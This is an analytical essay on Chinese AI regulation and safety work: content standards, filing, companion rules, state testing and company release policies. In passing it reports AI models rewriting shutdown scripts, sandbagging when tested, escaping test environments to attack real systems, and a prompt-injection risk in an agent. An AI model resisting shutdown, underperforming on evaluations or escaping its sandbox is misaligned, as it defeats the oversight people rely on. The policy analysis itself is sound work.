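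The premise that AI can be safe enough without independent scrutiny is the weakest. One reason is that companies can deceive state testers, for example by submitting a better-behaved model than the one they release. Brundage and colleagues set out four levels of confidence in an audit, the highest of which would rule out serious deception by the company, and say the top two are not yet feasible. Independent auditors face the same problem and, unlike them, a state can seize a company's computers. But thousands of outsiders use the released model and may notice what the testers missed.

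Pressure to approve a model is harder to deal with. A ministry that has spent years promoting a company will not want to announce that the company's best model is dangerous. The ruler could create a separate agency to check the ministry's work, as aviation separates accident investigators from regulators. That would help if an official were protecting a favourite company, but would do little good if the ruler wanted the model released.

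However, the prediction only requires rulers to believe this premise, whether or not it is true. A ruler who trusts the state's testers too much will still suppress independent scrutiny and end up with more dangerous AI than expected.

### What would refute the predictions

The first prediction is that autocrats readily supply control-oriented AI safety. It would be wrong if autocracies with strong AI industries enforced their political content rules but neglected everything else. Signs of this neglect would be testing offices with hardly any staff, incident reports that nobody read, and no model ever delayed because of a dangerous ability. Such governments would want censorship and would use the safety label mostly for appearance.

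The second prediction, that autocrats suppress independent scrutiny, would be wrong if domestic researchers regularly exposed senior officials or state surveillance and kept their jobs and freedom. Audits by foreigners wouldn't count, because the government cannot easily punish foreign auditors.

Autocrats could also suppress scrutiny for reasons unrelated to coordination. The second prediction would be right that they suppress it but wrong about the reason if they treated the virus test as harshly as an investigation of police surveillance, or if a researcher who published alone was in as much danger as one who organised the victims.

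Existing country comparisons are too coarse for these tests. The World Internet Conference found that more than 40 per cent of the countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for independent verification and continuous compliance review, but a verifier may report only to a ministry. Nearly 40 per cent reached the same level on an indicator that combines media oversight with public participation, risk communication and AI literacy, so a country could offset a censored press with good AI literacy teaching.

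A better test would compare what happened to researchers after they reported individual findings of similar seriousness. If those who organised victims or blamed senior officials fared no worse than those who reported privately to the regulator, the theory would be wrong about AI.

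## China's binding AI rules: content, registration and reporting

The first prediction, that autocrats readily supply control-oriented AI safety, is easiest to check against Chinese law. Chinese regulators have issued binding rules on AI since 2022. Most concern *anquan* (安全), which means both safety and security.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese speakers use *anquan* for both food safety and national security. China's main safety standard for chatbots gives its own English title as "Basic security requirements". CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), an English translation of the standard from a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly uses "safety" instead, because the standard deals more with accidents than with deliberate abuse or sabotage. Neither word fits the whole text, whose list of risks includes both grossly inaccurate medical information and incitement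 to overthrow the socialist system.

The term *anquan* covers both removing jokes about the leadership and stopping chatbots from encouraging suicide. The number of Chinese documents about "AI safety" is therefore a poor guide to what the government is trying to prevent, and what companies have to do is a better one.

### From training data to release

Under the standard, a company building a chatbot for the Chinese public has to sample each proposed data source, such as a website, before collecting anything from it. If more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company has to reject the whole source. It samples again after collection, with the same limit, and then filters everything that remains. When an assessor reads at least 4,000 items, at least 96 per cent of them should be clean.

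The 5 per cent limit applies to whole sources, so excluding a news site could remove thousands of harmless articles along with the forbidden ones. A model trained without those articles may have no information about an event, which is harder for outsiders to detect than a refusal to discuss it. But Casademunt and colleagues found Chinese models that still contained accurate facts about the Tiananmen protests, so filtering evidently misses a good deal of forbidden material.

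The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 listed risks and updates them every month. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must contain none of the risks.

The company also writes 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on the refusal list and no more than 5 per cent of those on the answer list. Since the answer list must include questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

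These tests are much stricter about politics than about health. The standard requires only 20 of the 2,000 general questions to cover dangers to physical or mental health, and it does not require any on the refusal list. A chatbot that answered all 20 dangerously but made no other mistakes could score about 99 per cent on the general test and also pass the refusal test. But at least 60 of the 500 questions on the refusal list must cover subversion, national security and separatism, and a chatbot that answered all 60 would fail because it would refuse at most 88 per cent of the list.

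SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes an earlier version of the safety standard as a clear benchmark for the assessment that China's 2023 generative AI measures require. Once the chatbot passes, the company files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. According to the regulator's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), filing is for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society. An app that only uses someone else's filed model registers with a local office instead. Either way, the app must display the model's name and its filing or registration number.

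Chinese regulators decide who must file by asking whether an AI service could help people act together. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs use a very similar test to decide which public goods are coordination goods.

After release, the labelling rules require the company to mark the chatbot's output with a visible label and with hidden metadata that name the provider and give the item a number. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then record who received it and keep that record for at least six months. The metadata do not name the user, though a company that knows its users could often work out who made a satirical cartoon.

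Users of AI services in China are usually not anonymous. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a law firm's guide, lists real-identity verification among the duties under the 2023 rules on deep synthesis, which cover AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Even a chatbot that runs entirely on a phone must have a keyword filter and keep safety logs that the phone can upload or export.

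Finally, companies have reporting duties under the 2023 measures, which AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* reproduces in English. A company that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and tell the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. That protects the public if a user is planning a bombing, but it could also apply to a user organising a banned march.

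### What the 31 risks cover

The standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and content too inaccurate or unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine. The first group contains both subversion and pornography, so the groups don't reliably show which risks are political. The table below sorts the risks by subject instead.

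| Subject | Risks | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly political | Subversion; harm to national security, interests or image; separatism and social instability | 3 |
| Easily put to political use | Terrorism and extremism; false and harmful information; anything else the law prohibits | 3 |
| Hatred and discrimination | Ethnic hatred and nine kinds of discrimination | 10 |
| Physical or mental harm | Violence, obscenity and pornography; danger to health | 2 |
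| Privacy | Privacy, personal information and use of a person's likeness | 3 |
| Other personal rights | Reputation, honour and other rights | 3 |
| Commercial violations | Copyright and other intellectual property, trade secrets, business ethics, unfair competition and other violations | 5 |
| Poor answers | Gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness | 2 |
| Fraud | None by name | 0 |

Only three of the 31 risks are plainly political, or six on a broader count, while far more concern discrimination. The list does not mention fraud by name, although its entries on false information and breaches of business ethics could cover some of it. It also leaves out cyberattacks, help with making weapons and loss of control.

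CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), which translates an earlier draft of the standard, nevertheless describes it as aimed mainly at content the Communist Party finds objectionable. The required keyword list gives this view some support. It must have at least 10,000 entries, including at least 200 for each of the eight "core values" risks and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none are required for privacy or danger to health. These minimums add up to only 2,500, so companies choose the subjects of the other 7,500, and those that fear political trouble will probably choose political ones.

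The vaguer risks can also become political when someone turns them into test questions. In the sample questions that Colville of the China Media Project examined, academic research and public artworks could count as terrorism or extremism, and negative foreign opinion of China could be a risk to national security. A body involved in drafting the standard helped write these questions, but they were sold as a supplement to the standard and are not part of it.

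### Legal force and penalties

China has no single AI law. A company has to follow a national statute, several sets of rules from government departments, and technical standards.

| Rule | In force since | Legal force | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommendation rules | 1 March 2022 | Binding department rules | Warnings, then fines of up to 100,000 yuan |
| Deep synthesis rules | 10 January 2023 | Binding department rules | Penalties under other laws |
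| Generative AI measures | 15 August 2023 | Binding department rules | Penalties under other laws; otherwise warnings and suspension of the service |
| Labelling measures and standard | 1 September 2025 | Binding rules and a mandatory standard | Penalties under other laws |
| Basic safety requirements for generative AI | 1 November 2025 | Recommended standard | None directly, but a company may be unable to file |
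| Amended Cybersecurity Law | 1 January 2026 | National statute | Fines of up to 10 million yuan |
| AI-companion rules | 15 July 2026 | Binding department rules | Fines of up to 200,000 yuan and closure of the service |

Unlike the others, the standard with the 31 risks is officially only a recommendation. But it is intended to support filing, and a company that ignored it would have trouble showing that its chatbot was safe, so the standard is close to compulsory for public chatbots.

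The algorithm rules apply to feeds, search results and online shops as well as to generated content. Platforms may not use a customer's habits to charge unreasonable prices, and must let users turn off personalised recommendations (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*). They must also file with the regulator any algorithm that can shape opinion or mobilise people.

The Law Library of Congress' *China* (2026) describes the Cybersecurity Law as the core of China's legislation in this field. The first amendment to the law since it took effect in 2017 affirms state support for AI development and increases fines. A platform that fails to remove prohibited content can now be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are especially serious, up from a previous maximum of 500,000 yuan. CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) gives the full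 text in English.

For a large company, even the new maximum fine is small compared with the cost of losing a product, so the power to keep a chatbot off the market gives a regulator much more leverage than the fines do. The companion rules also require app stores to check whether an app has completed its safety assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules.

### Filing and enforcement in 2026

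By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 apps or functions that use filed models. The totals on 30 June were 988 and 598, according to *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Subtracting the June totals and the September and October additions from the October totals gives the numbers added in July and August.

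| Months in 2026 | New filings | New registrations |
|---|---|---|
| May and June | 120 | 68 |
| July and August | 124 | 133 |
| September and October | 133 | 224 |

Filings have grown slowly, while registrations have more than tripled. Developers are apparently building more apps on models that the regulator has already accepted. This makes regulation easier because a check on one model affects every app that uses it, but any problem the regulator misses in that model also affects them all.

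The announcements list only services that completed the process, so readers cannot tell from them how many failed or why. The totals could be the same whether the regulator rejected dozens of dangerous models or checked only political answers.

China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that labelling requirements and new sector-specific rules drove an increase in enforcement during the year. This is some evidence that regulators care about more than political speech, though labels can also serve political purposes. In its introduction to the safety standard, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the more demanding parts while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models so quickly.

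Much of the checking also happens on paper. Under the companion rules, provincial offices review companies' assessment reports once a year and can inspect a company that has not done its assessment properly. Guo (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, quotes Fan Kefeng, deputy head of a state standards institute, as saying that regulators still need to work out more detailed supervision and coordinate better across departments. So the system clearly processes many services, but there is much less evidence of how carefully regulators examine each one.

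### Do the rules explain what Chinese models refuse?

Liu and colleagues, Noels and colleagues, and *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* all found political refusals or omissions in Chinese models. In 2025, Colville tried a few questions himself, asking three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead, while Alibaba's Qwen recommended some but added official talking points. This was an informal test without Western models for comparison, so it cannot show how common such answers are.

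Colville reached the DeepSeek model through another company's service, so a filter on DeepSeek's website could not have caused the evasive answer. The model had probably learned to answer that way. Developers who build on such a model may therefore pass on its way of answering political questions without meaning to.

The official refusal limits do not by themselves explain why Chinese models refuse so much. The standard allows a chatbot to refuse up to 5 per cent of the questions it should answer, but the four Chinese models that Liu and colleagues tested refused 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues chose politically sensitive requests, while a company can fill its own answer list with easy questions about festivals and rivers. But this freedom also means that a chatbot can pass the test and still refuse any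 harmless request that the company left off the list.

None of this shows that the rules cause the refusals. A better test would compare versions of the same model before and after filing, or versions for users inside and outside China. If the versions differed only in their political answers, regulation would be a much more convincing explanation.

### Censorship and consumer protection

The companion rules make it hard to read all these rules as censorship with some consumer protection added for appearance, although the filing test and the refusal list fit that reading well.

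These rules cover services that imitate a person and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual girlfriend or a companion for an elderly widower. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, gives all 32 articles. The rules ban virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other companion. Companies may not aim to replace human contact or create dependence. They must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use and let them leave without the companion prolonging the conversation.

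Two of the requirements on companies do little to stop citizens organising. If a user shows clear signs of suicidal intent, the company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact. It also needs the user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from their conversations, unless the law provides otherwise.

The Legal Daily commentary *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) argues that Chinese regulation has moved from data and algorithms to content, and now to relationships between people and machines. An AI companion could manipulate someone over several months without producing a forbidden sentence. Keyword filters cannot prevent this, so regulators have to look at how the company designed the service and what it was trying to achieve.

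The drafting history shows how far the government would go to protect consumers. According to Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), the December 2025 draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user has suicidal thoughts. The final rules only require companies to take "necessary" measures and call a contact, which is cheaper and easier with millions of users. But protections for children became stricter, even though the ban on virtual partners for minors makes companies lose customers.

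The companion rules still begin their list of prohibited content with threats to national security and subversion. Some of the consumer protections also give the state access to more information. Companies must collect users' ages and emergency contacts, and may share conversations with third parties without consent where the law allows it. The rules may be valuable protection for a lonely teenager, but the company would also hold very private conversations that the police might be able to obtain.

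Censorship was probably the larger influence on the filing system, and consumer protection on the companion rules. The two purposes are politically compatible. Protecting children from addictive chatbots is an ordinary public good, like health care, so an autocrat has good reason to supply it.

### Could content rules become rules against disasters?

A more hopeful argument is that the rules build regulatory capacity, whatever their original purpose. China already has a legal way to keep a chatbot off the market, companies used to testing before release, and officials who can demand the results. Regulators could expand the required tests to include questions about making a dangerous virus, or make companies publish plans for dealing with severe risks. They would not have to create a new agency or persuade companies to accept regulation.

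The standard's history suggests that this could happen fairly quickly. China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document in February 2024, and a much more detailed national standard followed in April 2025. Companies including Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek took part in the drafting, alongside universities and a police research institute. The same committee has since published a 90-page report on AI agents. According to Concordia AI, the report covers 11 threats, proposes eight new standards and focuses mostly on near-term problems such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools.

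Other rules could build expertise outside the content regulators. In early 2026, ten government bodies issued measures requiring universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees to review AI projects. Outside experts must also review certain high-risk projects. The committees may turn out to be a formality, but they review projects before the work goes ahead, when there is no finished chatbot to test.

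Testing what a chatbot *will* say is different from testing what a model *can* do. A chatbot passes a content test if it refuses to explain how to grow a virus, but the underlying model may still contain the knowledge, and someone who downloads it may be able to remove the refusal. To find out how dangerous the model is, skilled biologists would have to spend days trying to get useful help from it, and a longer list of keywords could not replace that work.

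Timing is also a problem, because the filing rules apply to services for the public, so a company can develop a model and use it internally without filing. Exempting internal use makes sense if the danger is a forbidden answer reaching millions of people, but it makes less sense for loss of control. A capable AI agent could disable its monitoring or copy itself to another computer before the company released anything. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 discusses such dangers, but it is guidance, and the binding filing rules do not require companies to test for them.

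Officials also might not use new powers for new purposes. A censor can lose their career over one forbidden answer, but a failure to test whether a model could help someone make a virus may never come to light if nobody makes one. The capacity argument is therefore strong on legal powers and the habit of testing before release, but weak on scientific skill and incentives. I expect China could order catastrophic-risk testing quickly but would need much longer to do it well.

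### The first prediction so far

China clearly supplies the kinds of control-oriented safety that the first prediction describes. It has rules on content, registration and reporting, many companies comply with them, and regulators have kept adding duties. The rules also cover much more than politics, which is evidence against the possibility that an autocracy would neglect everything except censorship. However, the laws are better evidence of what the government wants than of what it enforces.

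The support is much weaker for severe misuse and loss of control, which threaten the ruler as well as the public. If autocrats readily supported any safety work that kept its findings within the state, we would expect the main standard to require tests of whether models help with cyberattacks and weapons. Companies could send the results privately to the regulator, so citizens would learn nothing that helped them organise. Yet the standard requires at least 50 test questions on incitement to subversion and none specifically on help with building a weapon. Fear of an opposition can explain the censorship of chatbots but not why the government has been slower to require confidential tests for these dangers.

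## China's work on catastrophic AI risk

Chinese state bodies have addressed weapons and loss of control far more through guidance, research and voluntary testing than through binding rules. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) counts such dangers as catastrophic if they could cause at least billions of dollars of damage, a threshold consistent with the most severe tier in China's national plan for natural disasters. Work on these risks is a good test of whether Chinese AI safety goes beyond censorship, because a model that helps someone spread a virus is equally dangerous whether or not its output is political.

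### Framework 3.0

In September 2026, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee behind the chatbot standard, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). This long official account of AI's dangers is the third version in three years. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee drafted it with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China.

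Citing industry reports, TC260 says several of these dangers have already happened. When a user told them to shut down, some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others noticed they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some escaped from a test environment and broke into real outside systems to get a better score. TC260 notes that such behavior makes safety tests less reliable.

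The framework also says that an AI agent may attack another system to finish a legitimate task, which could cause widespread damage without warning. TC260 is vaguer about self-improvement. It sees signs that AI is speeding up its own development and calls for vigilance in case progress outruns people's ability to predict and control it.

TC260 recommends grading AI systems by how people use them, how capable they are and how widely they have spread, then matching precautions to the grade. Developers, service providers and users would each have their own safety duties. TC260 also calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. A nine-page annex covers the management of AI agents.

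None of this is binding, since TC260's stated aim is to build consensus on good practice. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates to the framework as a way for the Cyberspace Administration to keep its influence. TC260 also calls innovation the first priority, and its list of safety risks includes foreign export controls that cut off chips and software. Those controls hurt Chinese industry, but few people elsewhere would call them an AI safety risk.

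The earlier versions were more speculative. Version 1.0, from September 2024, left open the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Version 2.0, a year later, added a possible sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control. It also introduced risk grading, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, read version 2.0 as a statement of how technical experts and policy advisers see the risks. On that reading, it is weaker evidence of what the leadership would enforce.

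Some of the ideas have moved closer to regulation. In guidelines issued in May 2026, the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies told developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and to leave final decisions to the user. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed going further by letting the central government suspend the development of extremely dangerous AI, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

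### State testers and laboratories

In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, and one of its vice-chairs comes from a research institute of the police ministry. Zhou called for anticipating the risks of the most advanced models at the group's first meeting, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. But TC260's priorities for 2026, published days later, mostly covered issues closer to everyday products, including companion chatbots, personal data and AI agents. They had no separate item on weapons or loss of control.

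The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests AI models. In November 2025 it published results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating nine as medium risk and two as high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could do real harm without changes, according to AI Safety in China.

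These tests are good evidence that state-backed testing goes beyond content control, at least for cyberattacks. They are unrelated to political speech, and the results were unflattering to some of China's best-known AI companies.

The evidence on other catastrophic risks is thinner. In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. But the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only some of the new subjects, and its first results were about AI agents that run on personal devices. Companies also seem to take part voluntarily, since ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes CAICT as inviting them to register.

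State bodies moved much faster when a risky product became popular. OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's computer, spread rapidly in China in early 2026. A government vulnerability database warned about it on 5 February. In March, the national cybersecurity emergency team explained that hidden instructions on a web page could make the agent leak data. The Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". The topic drew more than a million views on the social network RedNote. TC260 drafted a guide to installing, using and removing the software.

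An agent leaking passwords is far less serious than a catastrophe, but finding and stopping such misbehaviour takes some of the skills needed to prevent one. The warnings also gave safety information directly to the public, because telling people to check their settings carried little political risk.

Shanghai AI Laboratory does research and also helps write standards. Its risk framework sets "yellow lines" that call for caution and "red lines" that a model must not cross. With two partners, it also built PACEbench, a test of whether AI can break into realistic computer networks. The seven models in the original study, from late 2025, could exploit some simple weaknesses, but none got past real defences such as web firewalls. But a year later, the Chinese company MiniMax reported that its M4 model could break out of a test environment and attack the company's own systems.

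China also has an official counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association. Leading Chinese institutions launched it in February 2025, around the time of an international summit in France. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), China was then talking more concretely about catastrophic risks while putting more weight on AI as a source of economic growth. The association's Chinese name means "research network", which probably describes it better than "institute".

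Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, to replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance abroad. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement. However, it mainly helps developing countries get infrastructure and training, so it is no substitute for a national laboratory that tests dangerous models.

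### How much money goes to safety?

Nobody seems to have published a total for Chinese government grants to AI safety, or separate safety budgets for Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT or the association. Paper counts give a rough idea of activity. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Of the 28 main research groups, 20 were at universities, and Shanghai AI Laboratory co-wrote about a tenth of the papers. Most leading Chinese universities are public, so the state probably pays for much of this work through salaries.

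Figures for capability spending are easier to find. Alibaba alone promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan over three years on cloud computing and AI infrastructure. If each of the 57 safety papers cost 1 million yuan, which is purely a guess, a year of papers at that monthly rate would cost about 680 million yuan, or roughly half of one per cent of Alibaba's planned yearly spending. The comparison is crude, because it leaves out safety engineers inside companies and any secret government work, while Alibaba's total covers much more than training models. But even at ten times the cost per paper, the research would come to only about a twentieth of Alibaba's planned yearly spending.

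The government's "AI+" programme also targets more than 70 per cent uptake of AI agents and new smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. There appears to be no similar public target for safety.

Private donors do not obviously fill the gap. Chinese social organisations and Red Cross bodies received 14.6 billion yuan for scientific research in 2023, but the figures do not show how much, if any, went to AI safety. Nick Corvino, who writes about Chinese AI for the newsletter ChinaTalk, says independent safety researchers have "basically no money". Foreign charities must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, which makes it harder for them to help.

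### What companies hold back

DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks on 3 December 2026. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) reports that before the company releases a model's weights, it will test the model without the filters that protect users of its website. This is sensible because people who download the weights do not get those filters.

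The rules for releasing weights depend on how a model compares with existing models in each area of risk.

| Tier | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services | Further risk analysis, strict safeguards and approval by the ethics committee |
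| L3 | At least equal to the leading models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the company's limit for acceptable risk |

ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is too high. This goes well beyond what the filing rules require.

The tiers have a weakness, though. If a rival releases an open model that is very good at designing toxins and DeepSeek's next model is slightly worse at it, DeepSeek's model falls into L1, even if it would have been in L3 a year earlier. This is partly reasonable, since a second such model adds less danger than the first. But if every company reasons this way, one careless release weakens the safety standard for all of them.

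Outsiders also cannot check the safety margin, because DeepSeek records it internally. The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal and product teams among others, and invites outside experts when it sees a need. Liu notes that companies may not keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The government now requires AI companies to have ethics committees, so DeepSeek's may be partly a response to regulation.

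MiniMax restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and will offer them separately to a small group of approved Chinese research institutions, according to a report in the state newspaper Global Times (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, and Moonshot limited its Kimi model's help with cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China.

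These restrictions may have motives other than safety. MiniMax said M4 could break published encryption schemes and find serious unknown flaws in widely used software. Criminals could do harm with both abilities, and a government would find them valuable. China also introduced new export controls on AI in the autumn of 2026. Sharing the restricted abilities only with Chinese institutions could be meant to guard against hackers, to deny foreigners an advantage, or both.

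### Evidence that catastrophic risk has low priority

People who talk to Chinese officials and developers give a less encouraging picture than the published frameworks do. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society attended the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he writes that regulators still focused on keeping content politically acceptable, and that leading laboratories treated safety as a legal obligation rather than a research priority. The laboratories mostly did not prioritise loss of control, though some safety institutions were paying it more attention.

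These are impressions from conversations at one conference, and they predate both Framework 3.0 and DeepSeek's policy. Other observers have noticed much the same. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market in which vendors sell companies help with filing to the government. Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026) that companies worry more about politically sensitive output, which could endanger their business now, than about a catastrophe that may never happen.

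In its written priorities, CAICT ranks risks by severity, likelihood and how mature the technology is. It rates loss of control of a very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority, because it would be extremely serious but seemed unlikely in the near term. CAICT still recommended monitoring the risk and preparing for it.

The ranking was more reasonable when CAICT published it in November 2025 than it is now. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. Both incidents involved AI evading controls, though neither threatened humanity. CAICT's report also left out biological, chemical and nuclear misuse. That omission is harder to defend, because these dangers do not depend on a future superintelligence.

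### Beijing rejects a slowdown

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require Chinese cooperation. China's foreign ministry called talk of a slowdown "fearmongering", and state media compared it to Cold War tactics. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said Beijing sees AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

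This is evidence against the idea that the Chinese government would make large sacrifices to prevent a catastrophe. It is much weaker evidence that the government does not believe in the danger. An agreement to slow down could leave China permanently behind, so a government that took the risk seriously might still refuse one proposed by an American company. President Trump opposed a slowdown too. At their summit that month, he and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for discussing incidents.

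Chinese officials may also be more confident that they could stop a dangerous system. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) suggests that Beijing could respond to rogue AI by shutting the system down, cutting off the internet and detaining the people responsible. These powers would give the government an advantage in an emergency at home, but they would be much less useful if the system had already copied itself to computers abroad or had hidden its behaviour until it was too late to stop it.

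### Regime, public or standing abroad?

The government might do this work to protect the regime, to protect the public or to gain standing abroad. Most of the evidence fits all three motives, because an AI-designed virus would kill citizens, threaten the government and damage China's reputation.

One can tell the motives apart by looking for costly steps that only one of them explains. In *How China became climate-pilled* (2026), Chan applies this method to climate policy. He argues that because China has plenty of coal, energy security alone cannot explain why it is trying to move away from it, so Chinese leaders must also care about climate change itself.

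China's desire for international standing explains some of its AI work well. Launching the association alongside an international summit gave China a counterpart to foreign safety institutes before it had a comparable testing organisation. Xi has also called for global rules and for measures to "forestall loss of control", as MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) records, and such statements require little sacrifice.

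It is unclear whether foreign prestige also explains Framework 3.0. TC260 published it with a full English translation ten days before the Xi–Trump summit, but versions 1.0 and 2.0 also came out in September, so the timing may just reflect an annual routine. Foreign prestige does not explain why several agencies told Chinese users how to install OpenClaw safely.

The goal of protecting the regime better explains the order of priorities. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk. He began with political security, warning that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and cause unrest. He also wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. His proposals included stronger Party leadership and better risk monitoring, but not slower development.

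Public protection is the hardest motive to isolate, because a ruler who wants to stay in power also wants to prevent disasters. The following evidence would help to isolate it.

| Evidence | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Safety bodies become inactive when there are no foreign meetings to attend | Standing abroad matters most |
| Testers get far more money to detect fake videos of leaders than to prevent biological misuse | Protecting the regime matters most |
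| Regulators quietly delay a leading Chinese model because it could help make a virus | The concern is about real harm, not reputation |
| Police and military AI must pass the same shutdown tests as commercial AI, with no exemption for the state | Protecting the public matters even when it limits the state |

How the state treats its own AI would be especially revealing. In September 2026, a Chinese diplomat at the United Nations urged governments to be cautious about military AI. But Lee finds little sign in the Chinese armed forces' published doctrine that anyone there favours restraint.

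### Is "readily fund" justified?

The Chinese government permits and supports research on catastrophic AI risk. State bodies publish risk frameworks and test models for cyberattack risks, and they have put the head of a leading laboratory in charge of safety standards. This fits the argument that autocracies suppress coordination goods but allow other public goods, since better shutdown tests do little to help people organise protests.

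But a ruler with no reason to suppress research may still have no reason to pay for it. Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler with a small winning coalition would spend modestly even on research that posed no threat. "Readily fund" is too strong because the figures show more papers and institutions but not how much the government spends.

Computing power may be easier to track than grants. Chinese developers told Graylin that American export controls leave them with too little of it for thorough safety testing. They have a motive to say so because they want more chips, but it may well be true. Local governments already give AI companies limited amounts of computing power to attract them. If these governments reserved some for tests of biological misuse and loss of control, that would be much better evidence of willingness to spend resources on safety than another edition of the framework.

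## Who may examine and criticise AI systems in China

Chinese AI models receive a fair amount of public criticism from inside China, although the second prediction, that autocrats suppress independent scrutiny, implies there should be little. By the end of 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* had counted more than 40 Chinese evaluations of AI safety, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests of advanced models. It is harder to say what these evaluators choose to test and who could stop them from publishing.

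### State testers and universities

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, issues certificates to companies that volunteer for its tests and publicises results. It named the three companies involved in its 2025 tests of coding models, but most of its results are anonymous, as ChinAI points out. For instance, CAICT reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model gave harmful answers 200 per cent more often when testers tried to trick it. The developer can fix the problem, but people who use the model can't tell that the warning is about it.

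Companies might stop volunteering if CAICT embarrassed them, so the reason for the anonymity need not be political. A voluntary scheme in a democracy would have the same difficulty.

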